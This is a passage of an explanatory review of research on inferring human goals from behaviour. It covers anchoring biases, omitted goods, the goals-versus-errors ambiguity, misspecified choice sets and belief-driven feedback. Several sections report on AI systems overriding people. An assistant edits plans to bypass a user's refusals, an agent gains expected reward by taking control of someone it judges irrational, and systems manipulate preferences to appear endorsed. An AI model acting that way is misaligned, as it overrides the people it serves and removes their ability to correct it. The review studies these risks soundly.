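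De Peuter and Kaski tested this on planning a day trip. Each simulated user chose among 100 attractions, and the value of a trip depended on which topics interested her and how much she minded paying for admission. About half the users also had an anchoring bias, a reluctance to make large changes to a plan, and refused to add anything more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a user turns down a distant art museum, the assistant might conclude that she dislikes art. It could check by suggesting a gallery near her route. If she accepts, distance was probably the problem.

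Across 75 simulated trips, users who received this advice had better plans than users of any competing method after making 18 or more decisions. The competing methods mostly tried to learn the reward and then make the decisions themselves. Versions of the assistant that assumed everyone had the bias, or that no one did, instead of estimating it, gave significantly worse results after 11 interactions.

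In a second test, users managed stocks of three products while falsely believing that demand was higher or lower than it was. Those who received advice averaged 185.5 points, against 123.7 without help. An assistant that knew the true reward and made every decision itself averaged only slightly more, at 187.6. These results are impressive, but the users were all simulated and behaved according to the same general model that the assistant used to interpret them.

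The anchoring bias also shows how this approach can still fail. De Peuter and Kaski treat the 500-metre limit as a flaw in the user's planning, so by their definition she would be better off without it. A real tourist who has a bad knee or hates walking would turn down the same museums. If the list of possible rewards has no term for walking, the assistant will attribute that tourist's refusals to the bias.

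The tourist with the bad knee can keep refusing an assistant that only gives advice. De Peuter and Kaski also tested a version that can edit the plan directly, and it outperformed the competing methods after only 8 interactions. They say one of its advantages is that it can bypass the user when anchoring would make her reject a good suggestion. But if the assistant mistakes the tourist's unseen constraint for a bias, it could add a museum she can't walk to. De Peuter and Kaski accept that this version gives up some of the safety of advice, because the user cannot interrupt it when it makes a bad change. They credit much of the success of advice to users being able to ignore it when it is wrong.

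### What happens to the goods left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out conditions under which an agent with an incomplete reward will drive the goods missing from that reward down as far as they can go, rather than leave them alone.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so she cannot have as much as she likes of everything. Only a robot can change the world, and its reward covers some but not all of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to get more of something its reward does cover, so it would not have finished optimising.

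In the kitchen, for example, let $s$ be the number of soups and $g$ be how far the partner gets to pursue her side goal. Suppose that neither can be negative, that $s^2 + g^2$ cannot exceed 100, and that she values the sum $s + g$. The pair starts at $s = 6$ and $g = 8$, which is worth 14 to her. An agent rewarded only for soups keeps increasing $s$. This makes her slightly better off at first, since the sum peaks at about 14.1 when $s$ and $g$ are equal. But the sum is back to 14 at $s = 8$ and $g = 6$, and falls to 10 at $s = 10$ and $g = 0$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommendation website whose reward includes advertising revenue and engagement but omits diversity and the community's well-being.

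They also prove that the person's loss can be arbitrarily large, but the proof requires stronger assumptions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

The two systems from 2026 meet some of these assumptions. Side goals often compete with the task for limited time. Carrying ingredients to a counter or walking around a landmark takes steps that could have gone into making soup. But some preferences, such as a liking for one of two equally short routes, take no extra time, so a score-maximising agent gains no score by interfering with them.

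Both systems have far less control over the world than the robot does. The steering agent is one of two or three cooks in a 400-step game. The suggestion assistant cannot move, and a user who accepts 30% of its advice follows her own habits the rest of the time. The possible losses are also limited, since at worst a side goal in Overcooked goes a few minutes without progress.

So the theorems do not show that either system will eliminate its users' side goals, let alone harm them without limit. But the reasoning behind the first proof still applies on a smaller scale. Whenever one of these systems can gain points by giving up something its reward omits, its reward favors doing so, and it will succeed more often with partners who give way easily or usually take its advice.

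Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep all the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in its reward is a real gain for the person, but this is difficult when nobody knows what has been omitted. The second is for the person to keep revising the reward as she sees what the robot does. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant does something similar when it updates its estimate of the user's reward after each refusal, whereas the quality scores in Influence-Based Team Steering are fixed before the agent works with anyone.

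Adding the missing good to the reward does not fully solve the problem either, because the weights must also be right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a person who values one attribute twice as much as another, while the agent's reward reverses the weights. Suppose the partner in the kitchen values $2s + g$ and the agent maximises $s + 2g$ under the same limit as before. The agent will choose about 4.5 soups and 8.9 units of her side goal, which is worth 17.9 to her, when she could have had 22.4. Similarly, a designer who added a penalty for walking past the landmark would still need to know whether avoiding it was worth two extra steps or fifty to the user.

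## The proof that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

A designer trying to set the right penalty for walking past a landmark would have to know how much the user minds doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an agent can't learn this just by watching her, however long it watches. The agent also has to assume something about how she makes mistakes, and a preference for simple explanations can't replace that assumption.

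### A planner for every reward

To make the observer's job as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows the person's policy $\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never come up, and how the world responds to her actions. Watching her longer would teach it nothing. It only has to split the policy into a planner $p$ and a reward $R$, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

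Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

They call this proof trivial, and it does look like a trick. It works because a planner specifies how the person would act under every reward she might have had, while the observer only sees how she acts under the one she has. The observer can therefore fill in the rest of the planner however it likes.

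Take a woman who works on the fourth floor. She climbs the stairs every morning and takes the lift after lunch. All of these pairs fit her routine perfectly:

| Pair | What she wants | How she plans | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p, R)$ | The stairs every time | Does what she wants in the morning, but always takes the lift after lunch | Getting her onto the stairs after lunch |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | Follows this routine whatever she wants | Nothing |
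| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Exactly this routine | Always picks what she wants most at that moment | Leaving her alone |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Anything but this routine | Always picks what she wants least at that moment | Reversing both choices |
| $(-p, -R)$ | The lift every time | Does the opposite of what she wants in the morning, but always takes the lift after lunch | Getting her into the lift in the morning |

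Most people would guess that $(p, R)$ is the right pair, or perhaps that she likes her routine. Armstrong and Mindermann call $(p_\pi, 0)$, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ degenerate, because each puts the whole policy into either the planner or the reward. The reward $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The negative of a planner is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so every compatible pair has a counterpart with the opposite goal.

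An agent can't play safe by choosing a policy that does tolerably well under all these rewards. For any reward $R$, let $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ be the best and worst totals that any policy can reach, and let $V$ be the total that the agent's own policy reaches. Its regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ always add up to the same amount:

$$(V_{\max} - V) + (V - V_{\min}) = V_{\max} - V_{\min}$$

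At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half of that gap. So whatever the agent does, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017).

### Why simple explanations don't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. An observer could choose among planner-reward pairs in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity $K$ by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

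Running a compatible planner on its reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a line or two of extra code, such as "ignore the reward and output this policy". Together these facts give

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every compatible pair $(p, R)$, where $c$ is the small cost of the extra code. The same reasoning covers the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are among the simplest explanations of anything a person does. A sign-flipped pair costs only two minus signs more than the original. Simplicity therefore gives the observer no good reason to think that the woman wants the stairs rather than the lift.

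The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long. The proof assumes a language in which operations such as negation and picking the largest number take little code. Ordinary languages meet this assumption, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

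Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help much. Penalising slow programs does not rule out $(p_\pi, 0)$, which runs about as fast as the policy. Asking only for a simple reward favours a reward of zero, and asking only for a simple planner favours the greedy one. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use $(p_\pi, 0)$ in some situations and $(p_g, R_\pi)$ in the rest, which divides the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

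The proof covers only the bad explanations. The claim that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. A sensible explanation has to specify the exact size of every human bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

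The last argument is the weakest, since a simple rule may exist that nobody has found. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity leads the observer away from the sensible pair. Even if it is false, the sensible pair only ties with the degenerate ones and with its own opposite, so the observer still has no way to choose.

A better objection is that nobody would take the sign-flipped woman seriously, because people do not get everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and point out that people often reach the same verdict about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and think that a few of them, combined with enough data, might be sufficient to separate goals from errors.

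### The poker player

The degenerate pairs are absurd, but the same ambiguity can arise between two ordinary explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing Texas hold'em against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call or fold, either of which ends the hand, and she calls.

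Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In that case, she has inferred from his confidence that he holds the tens, and she calls in order to lose. The two rewards are exact opposites, but her call is rational under either one, given what she believes about his cards in each case.

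To help Alice, a friend who could see Bob's hand would need to know which reading was right. Suppose Bob doesn't have the tens. If Alice wants the money, she is doing well and needs no help. If she wants to flatter him, she is about to take his money by mistake, and the friend should tell her to fold.

They also write out Alice's reasoning as two short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the program would know what she wanted, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning her goals from her internal reasoning. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and human brains have no such labels. With a real Alice, an observer could show her Bob's cards and watch what she does. Even then, they note, the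 observer relies on many assumptions about how people work.

### Why an agent expects to gain by taking over

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann let the agent act on the person instead of just watching her. It can leave her with her usual policy or switch her to one that is optimal for a different reward, $R^a$. Their examples range from manipulative advertisements to coercive brain surgery. They say that an action overrides her reward when it puts her in a situation where her policy has high regret by that reward. If she was behaving optimally before, her regret after the switch is

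$$V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi^a}$$

where $\pi^a$ is the policy she now follows. By this definition, an agent that blocks the onions overrides a partner who likes onion soup.

But the definition only works with the right $R$. After the switch, her behaviour is also consistent with her being perfectly rational and wanting $R$ when the agent leaves her alone and $R^a$ when it interferes. She would then have no regret, so the agent would have overridden nothing. The paper considers such a reward very improbable, which is reasonable, but that judgement is again a normative assumption.

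The definition also has no neutral starting point. An agent that could make a confused person perfectly rational but leaves her as she is counts as overriding her, because her regret stays high. Most people would see a large difference between failing to correct someone and taking control of her. According to the appendix, the formalism does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

If the agent believes that the person is irrational, it expects to gain by taking over. Leaving her alone yields $V_R^{\pi}$ and switching her to the best policy yields $V_R^{*}$, so the expected gain equals the agent's estimate of her regret. If it has mistaken a side goal for an error, it will overestimate her regret and therefore the benefit of taking over.

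An agent can have reason to change even a rational person's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has 500 steps worth at most 1 point each, but her real goals are so hard to achieve that she can get at most 10 points. The agent gives a 1% chance that her goal is instead some strange reward. If the agent switched her behaviour to pursue that reward, she would collect it in full on every step afterwards and still earn 8 points by her real goals. Leaving her alone is worth 10 points, while switching her is worth $0.01 \times 500 + 0.99 \times 8$, or 12.92. The agent can also search for the strange reward that makes this sum largest.

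The argument assumes that the agent can change the human partner's behaviour at will and that only expected reward restrains it. An agent that can only stand in front of an ingredient has much less to gain. But the incentive can exist even if the designers mean no harm. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli and colleagues, 2017) argued that a robot serving human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational person, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe taking control from that person as the darker side of this argument.

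### When compliance looks like agreement

An agent that keeps learning while it influences people's behaviour has another problem, because it produces some of its own evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like the products.

In their work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues write $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. By their definition, a system influences her reward if $\theta$ develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing.

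After an agent blocks the onions, its kitchen partner may carry tomatoes because she has come to like tomato soup, because she has worked out that tomatoes earn a bonus, or because she has given way, with no relevant change in $\theta$. An agent that treats her choice as evidence of what she wants will infer in all three cases that she agrees with it and that the blocking was unnecessary or welcome.

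The problem gets worse if the objective judges everything by the person's final preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training language models on human ratings close to this, because people rate an output after seeing it. Under this objective, the system scores higher by converting Bob, even if it can act only once.

They propose a stricter test, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ passes if

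$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ the person could reach}$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person must like the result at least as much as if the system had stayed out of her life. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the conspiracies.

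But $\theta$ includes beliefs as well as preferences. A player who wrongly thinks that onions score more could veto help that she would welcome if she knew the rules, just as a player who actually prefers onions could. The test avoids harm by treating a mistaken objection like any other. Carroll and colleagues admit that it often permits only inaction.

They also found that the same mathematics could describe a case in which the influence seems desirable. Bob loses 100 the first time and gains 100 each time after that, which would also fit a man who dreads his first swimming lesson and loves the later ones. The formal model is identical in both cases, so whether the system has manipulated him or done him a favour depends on something outside the model.

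### What an observer can learn after making assumptions

The theorem applies to an observer that assumes nothing about the planner, but most practical methods assume a good deal. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, for instance, put specific biases into the model. This line of work infers biases together with preferences, including false beliefs, temptation and, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, short-sighted planning. As with the ten soups, the answer depends on which explanations the designer lists. Carroll and colleagues classify the approach as choosing one privileged reward by which to judge a person, a choice that needs a moral justification.

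In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. One source of such knowledge is a set of tasks on which researchers already know what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone does not determine the reward, and proposes using such tasks to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to rewards.

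This is a sensible way around the theorem when the known rewards are right. In a game study, however, the known reward is usually the score, which the researchers assume every player wants. Suppose the training set included a player with a secret instruction to move ingredients onto counters, and the researchers labelled her as wanting soup. The program would learn that people who want soup often make this kind of mistake, and it would then treat the next person who moved ingredients onto counters on purpose as making an error.

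A related ambiguity remains even when the observer assumes that people choose well, though work from 2025 and 2026 has made progress on it. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper, tries to separate what each agent wants for itself from how much it cares about the others. It finds that even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is, the agents' own rewards stay ambiguous unless the observer sees them in several different groups. In a shared kitchen, for example, a partner who always fetches what the team needs may want the soup or may just be helping the others.

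*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that a reward can perfectly explain how someone plays in one interaction but fail in another. A steering agent introduces a new policy, and two rewards that produce the same behaviour now may produce quite different responses to it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, and cites a 2022 proof that observing an expert in sufficiently varied environments lets an inferred reward carry over to new environments, even if the reward isn't fully identified.

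More variety helps in these cases because the observer already assumes something about how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer makes no such assumption, and cannot tell $(p, R)$ from $(-p, -R)$ even though it knows what the person would do in every situation.

### How wrong can the assumptions be?

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small flaw in the model distorts the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), whose first author also led the tomato study, shows that a small flaw can cause a large error in the worst case, but only a small error under certain conditions.

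The numbers $\theta$ describe the person's reward (here only her goal, not her beliefs or emotions). An observer assumes she follows a policy $\tilde\pi$, although her true policy is $\pi^*$, and picks the reward that makes her actions most likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between the two policies. It is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ.

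They prove that in the worst case, when actions are continuous, the gap can be as small as one likes in every situation and for every reward, while the squared error in $\theta$ is still more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The observer thinks she is noisily rational, and she nearly is. But when $\theta$ is extremely close to 0, she also wildly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The observer sees her pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is about 1, when it is about 0.

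Nobody is likely to have a quirk placed exactly where it will fool the observer, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan say themselves. Their second theorem rules such quirks out. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then on average over possible datasets,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\big)\big]$$

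The average on the right is over the situations $s$ that the person visits. With $c = 2$, for example, an average divergence of 0.05 keeps the expected squared error at or below 0.05, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

The constant $c$ comes from a condition that both policies must satisfy, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a rising $\theta$ has made an action less attractive, a further rise must not make it attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better should not make her switch to vanilla. The researchers found a simple counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who trusts the bound where its conditions fail could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

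Their experiments support the optimistic result. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the program had to infer the landing pad's location from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which misleads an observer that expects near-perfect flying. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real habits into the assumed model, the inferred location became steadily more accurate.

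The bound doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof, because it assumes that the data single out one true reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann show an observer cannot take for granted. The bound also compares the two policies at the true reward $\theta^*$, so nobody can calculate the divergence without already knowing what the person wants. In the Lunar Lander test, the researchers had that knowledge because they knew where the pad was. A sign-flipped model predicts every action correctly but is still very far from the truth by this measure, so a designer can't conclude from good predictions alone that the bound is small.

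### Borrowing the assumptions from human judgement

If people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, designers could ask people to label mistakes and train agents on the labels. An experiment on paternalism gives some idea of what those labels would contain. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied 303 "Choice Architects" in Cologne, people who decided which options a later participant would have.

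Each architect saw three options, such as €15 in six months, €2 today with €9 in six months, or €4 today with €2 in six months. She could remove up to two of them. She could also advise the chooser without removing anything, by writing to him or marking an option as inadvisable. Her own payment didn't depend on what she removed. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare him the effort of resisting it.

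Architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. About 38% never removed anything in these main rounds. When they restricted the choice, they said in 65% of cases that the smaller set was better for the chooser, and in about a quarter that it was worse.

The architects could have been correcting an error. Economists often assume that people overvalue money they can have immediately, and choose less patiently than they themselves would like. If the architects had this in mind, they should have restricted choosers less when Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week, since no money was then available immediately. They did expect choosers to be more patient under the delay, and were more patient themselves. But they restricted the choosers just as much, or slightly more. They seem to have objected to impatience itself, whether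 or not it came from a lapse of self-control.

The architects' own tastes also mattered. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish two ways architects might judge others by themselves. If they projected their mistakes, they would remove the options they regret falling for, so less patient architects would be stricter. If they projected their ideals, they would push others towards what they themselves prefer, so more patient architects would be stricter. The data clearly favoured the second pattern. The architects had made their own choices online three to six days earlier, in a different format, so they were less likely to be just trying to look consistent. They also wrongly expected other people to choose much as they did.

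In another condition, each chooser received two currencies, and the researchers secretly set his exchange rate between them. The architects therefore had no reason to disapprove of his preferences. They removed an option and described the restriction as helpful in 12% of these rounds, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones.

This result comes from one laboratory and one kind of decision, which the researchers chose partly because many people regard patience as a virtue. People labelling clumsy moves in a cooking game may have no such convictions. But the result is a reason to be careful about treating agreement between labellers as a sign of accuracy. A group of patient labellers would agree that an impatient person was making a mistake, and an agent trained on their labels would learn their preference for patience as if it were a fact about human error.

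In some rounds, the architects learned whether the chooser described himself as patient or impatient, and whether he said he was happy with this or often regretted his decisions. They restricted impatient choosers more if they reported regrets. The largest early payment they allowed was on average €0.31 lower than for impatient choosers who said they were content, on a menu where the maximum was €5. A record of choices would not have shown the architects whether a chooser had regrets, although Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

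## Partners who lack an option or a fact

The Choice Architects in Cologne knew which options the chooser had because they set the menu. An agent watching someone in a kitchen or a shop usually has to guess what her options are. It may assume she had an option she lacked, or knew something nobody had told her. Either error can lead the agent to mistake a sensible choice for a strange preference.

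### Peanuts in a flashy packet

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She hasn't noticed that the shop also sells a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

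Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot considers two possible shoppers. One wants value, so the cheap packet is worth 2 more to her. The other likes the packaging, so the flashy packet is worth 2 more. If $\beta$ is 1 and both shoppers compare the packets, the first buys the flashy one about 12% of the time and the second about 88%. A robot that starts with even odds and sees her buy the flashy packet once will be 88% confident that she likes the packaging. After three such purchases, it will be more than 99% confident. It should have stayed at 50%, because she had noticed only the flashy one.

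The shopper's problem is much the same as that of the cook who can't get tomatoes, but it is easier to fix because the shopper can take the cheap packet as soon as someone points it out.

### Which mistakes about options do harm

If a person picks something the robot thought was impossible, the robot at least learns that its list of her options is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then fall back on some safe behaviour. They focus on the harder cases, where her choice is on the robot's list but the rest of the list is wrong.

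They tested these cases with simulated people on grids containing patches of lava and a goal. The person showed the robot the best route available to her. The robot inferred from it how much she minded lava and long journeys, then planned its own route. The regret in this table is how much worse that route scored, by her true reward, than the one the robot would have taken if it had known her real options. It is negative when the robot's mistake happened to help.

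| Error in the robot's list | Did she have the best option on either list? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to the robot's route. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases. The worst had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the worst case in the row above.

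The first two rows cancel out exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Let $R(C, c)$ be the true reward that the robot earns after seeing her choose $c$ and assuming that she chose from the set $C$. If she really chose from $X$ and the robot assumes $Y$, its regret is

$$R(X, c) - R(Y, c)$$

If she would make the same choice from either set, swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret but leaves its size the same. The average regret is therefore zero when every mix-up is as likely as its reverse. Outside an experiment, the two are unlikely to be equally common. A designer who lists every move that a game permits will often include moves that a player hasn't noticed, but will rarely leave a move out.

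The kitchen example makes the disasters in the last row easier to understand. Suppose the partner's controller can't pick up tomatoes, so she can only make onion soup or do nothing. Doing nothing scores 0, onion soup 1 and tomato soup 2, and $\beta$ is again 1. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to her wanting to gain points and her wanting to lose them. She then makes an onion soup.

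| Options the agent thinks she had | Its confidence that she wants points |
|---|---|
| Nothing or onion (correct) | 73% |
| Nothing, onion or tomato | 50% |
| Onion or tomato | 27% |

The agent's last list includes an option she lacked and leaves out the one she rejected. Onion soup is the worst option on this list, so when she makes it, she seems to be trying to lose. After ten onion soups, the agent would be more than 99.99% sure of the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person has only two routes, both through lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot's list contains that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot concludes that she likes lava and long journeys.

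They suggest making the robot's list too long rather than too short. If the list includes everything she could have done, and she had at least two options that weren't equally good, her choice must be better than something on it. The peanut shopper had only one option, which is why the robot could get her taste exactly backwards even though its list left nothing out. But a long list can also keep the robot from learning. In the middle row of the kitchen table, the agent learns nothing from a soup that should have been evidence that she wanted points.

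A person can also overlook an option because of how they understand a word. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" can suggest the end of a journey. The robot treated the goal as one of several features of the grid. A route that ended elsewhere would have avoided the lava altogether, but she did not consider one, so she showed the robot a long route through lava. The robot took this as evidence about how she felt about lava, and its regret was 0.67.

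Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the sets of options at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The averages depend on how often each kind of error occurs, so their exact size is less useful to a designer than the reason for the reversals.

### A reward written from a wrong picture of the world

If the person writes the reward herself, the agent doesn't have to infer it, but her false beliefs can still affect what she writes. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) define misspecified rewards in terms of what the person expects the agent to do. An expectation is a limit on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never entering a particular room. She accepts a reward if every policy she thinks the agent might follow under it would meet her expectations. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy breaks one of them in the real world, which can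 happen even when the reward looks right to her.

In their example, an agent can press one of two switches and can do nothing more afterwards. The left switch leads to an unsafe state and the right switch to a safe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. She will accept only rewards that favour the left switch, and all of these send the agent to the unsafe state. A reward that favours the right switch would give her what she wants, but she would reject it as dangerous.

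They prove that there are cases in which no reward is both acceptable to the person and correct for the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a different difficulty, that too many rewards fit the person's behaviour. Here, the person's expectation is clear, but no reward can express it both in the world as she understands it and in the real one.

The example depends on the supervisor being able to reward only the press of a switch, since the agent earns reward only by acting and can't act after the press. If she could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. The problem is therefore most serious when a reward specifies how to do a job, and Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people do tend to write their strategies into rewards. A kitchen designer makes the supervisor's mistake if she awards points for standing at the left counter, because she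 thinks the plates are there, rather than for serving soup.

Their method uses a model of how the person believes the world works to infer the expectations behind the written reward. It finds the states that no optimal plan in her imagined world would visit, any of which she may want the agent to avoid, and the states that every optimal plan would visit, any of which may be a goal. It then looks for a plan that avoids all of the former and visits all of the latter in the real world. If there isn't one, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict.

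Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on small grids. In one, the agent could use a moving walkway that the person didn't know about. The method required between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid. They compared it with a simplified form of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as a clue to a single true one. That method involved no questions, and its plans broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method's plans broke none, but it had two advantages that a steering agent usually lacks. A program answered every question correctly, and the researchers supplied the person's beliefs at the start.

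### Things the tourist thought she would see anyway

A false belief can also hide a side goal. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. If she wants to see the river and the centre, she has no reason to say so, because she thinks every route goes that way. An agent that takes her request literally may send her by metro.

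Suppose she walks past the station entrance. If only travel time matters, this is a mistake, and she may take the metro once she hears about it. But she may also reply that she would rather see the river. In that case, she lacked a fact and also had an unstated goal, which she had no need to mention until she learned about the metro.

Tulli and colleagues look for such goals among bottlenecks, the states that a person believes every successful route must pass through. Their agent doesn't know exactly what she believes, so it collects the bottlenecks from many possible models of her beliefs. If it can find a route through all of them, it takes that route without asking her anything. Otherwise it asks about individual bottlenecks, choosing its questions to keep the average number as low as possible. The researchers assume only that she can recognise a place she wanted to visit, which is easier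 than listing every such place in advance.

On grids of 8 by 8 squares, the agent asked an average of about 3.2 questions, while asking about every candidate took about 11.6 in three of the four types of grid. The simulations had only three runs per setting, and Tulli and colleagues had not yet tried the method with people. The method also can't find a side goal that the person knew was optional. If she knew about a direct road but wanted the scenic one, the river was never a bottleneck in her model, so the agent would not ask about it.

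### Feedback from people who expect a slip

An experiment shows how strongly a belief can affect the feedback an agent learns from. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) had 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University, plan routes for a game character called Elfie. Everyone had the same goal of getting Elfie to a cookie without falling into a hole.

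The researchers randomly assigned each person to grassy or icy maps. They then told half the participants that the ground was stable and the other half that it was extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that made Elfie change her plan. They never saw her follow a plan, so nothing in the game could correct their beliefs.

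The best route depends heavily on whether the person believes the ground is slippery. The researchers' model for generating routes deducts 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. On slippery ground, stepping on a tile beside a hole gives Elfie a one-in-three chance of falling in, an average loss of about 33 points, so a ten-step detour is worthwhile. On stable ground, the same detour wastes 10 points. An agent that knows the ground is stable, and assumes the person knows it too, may see her take the detour and conclude that she prefers longer routes.

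People who read that the ground was stable thought a slip was less likely, by about 1.3 standard deviations on the grassy maps and 0.9 on the icy ones. Their feedback also moved towards the routes that suit stable ground, by about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. This effect did not differ significantly between the three types of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would not have stopped an agent from mistaking people's belief about the ground for a preference.

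Shaheen and colleagues also estimated how much of the change in feedback went through the participants' ratings of the risk. From their figures, it was a little over half on the grassy maps and about a third on the icy ones. The rest is open to interpretation. A single five-point rating may have been too crude to capture everything participants believed about the ground. Some may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers tried to discourage this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but one description opened with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!"

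People can often learn by watching an agent in ordinary use, but Shaheen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. A cautious user who thinks the edge is dangerous may never let the agent go near it, and so never find out that it is safe.

### Supply the fact or the option

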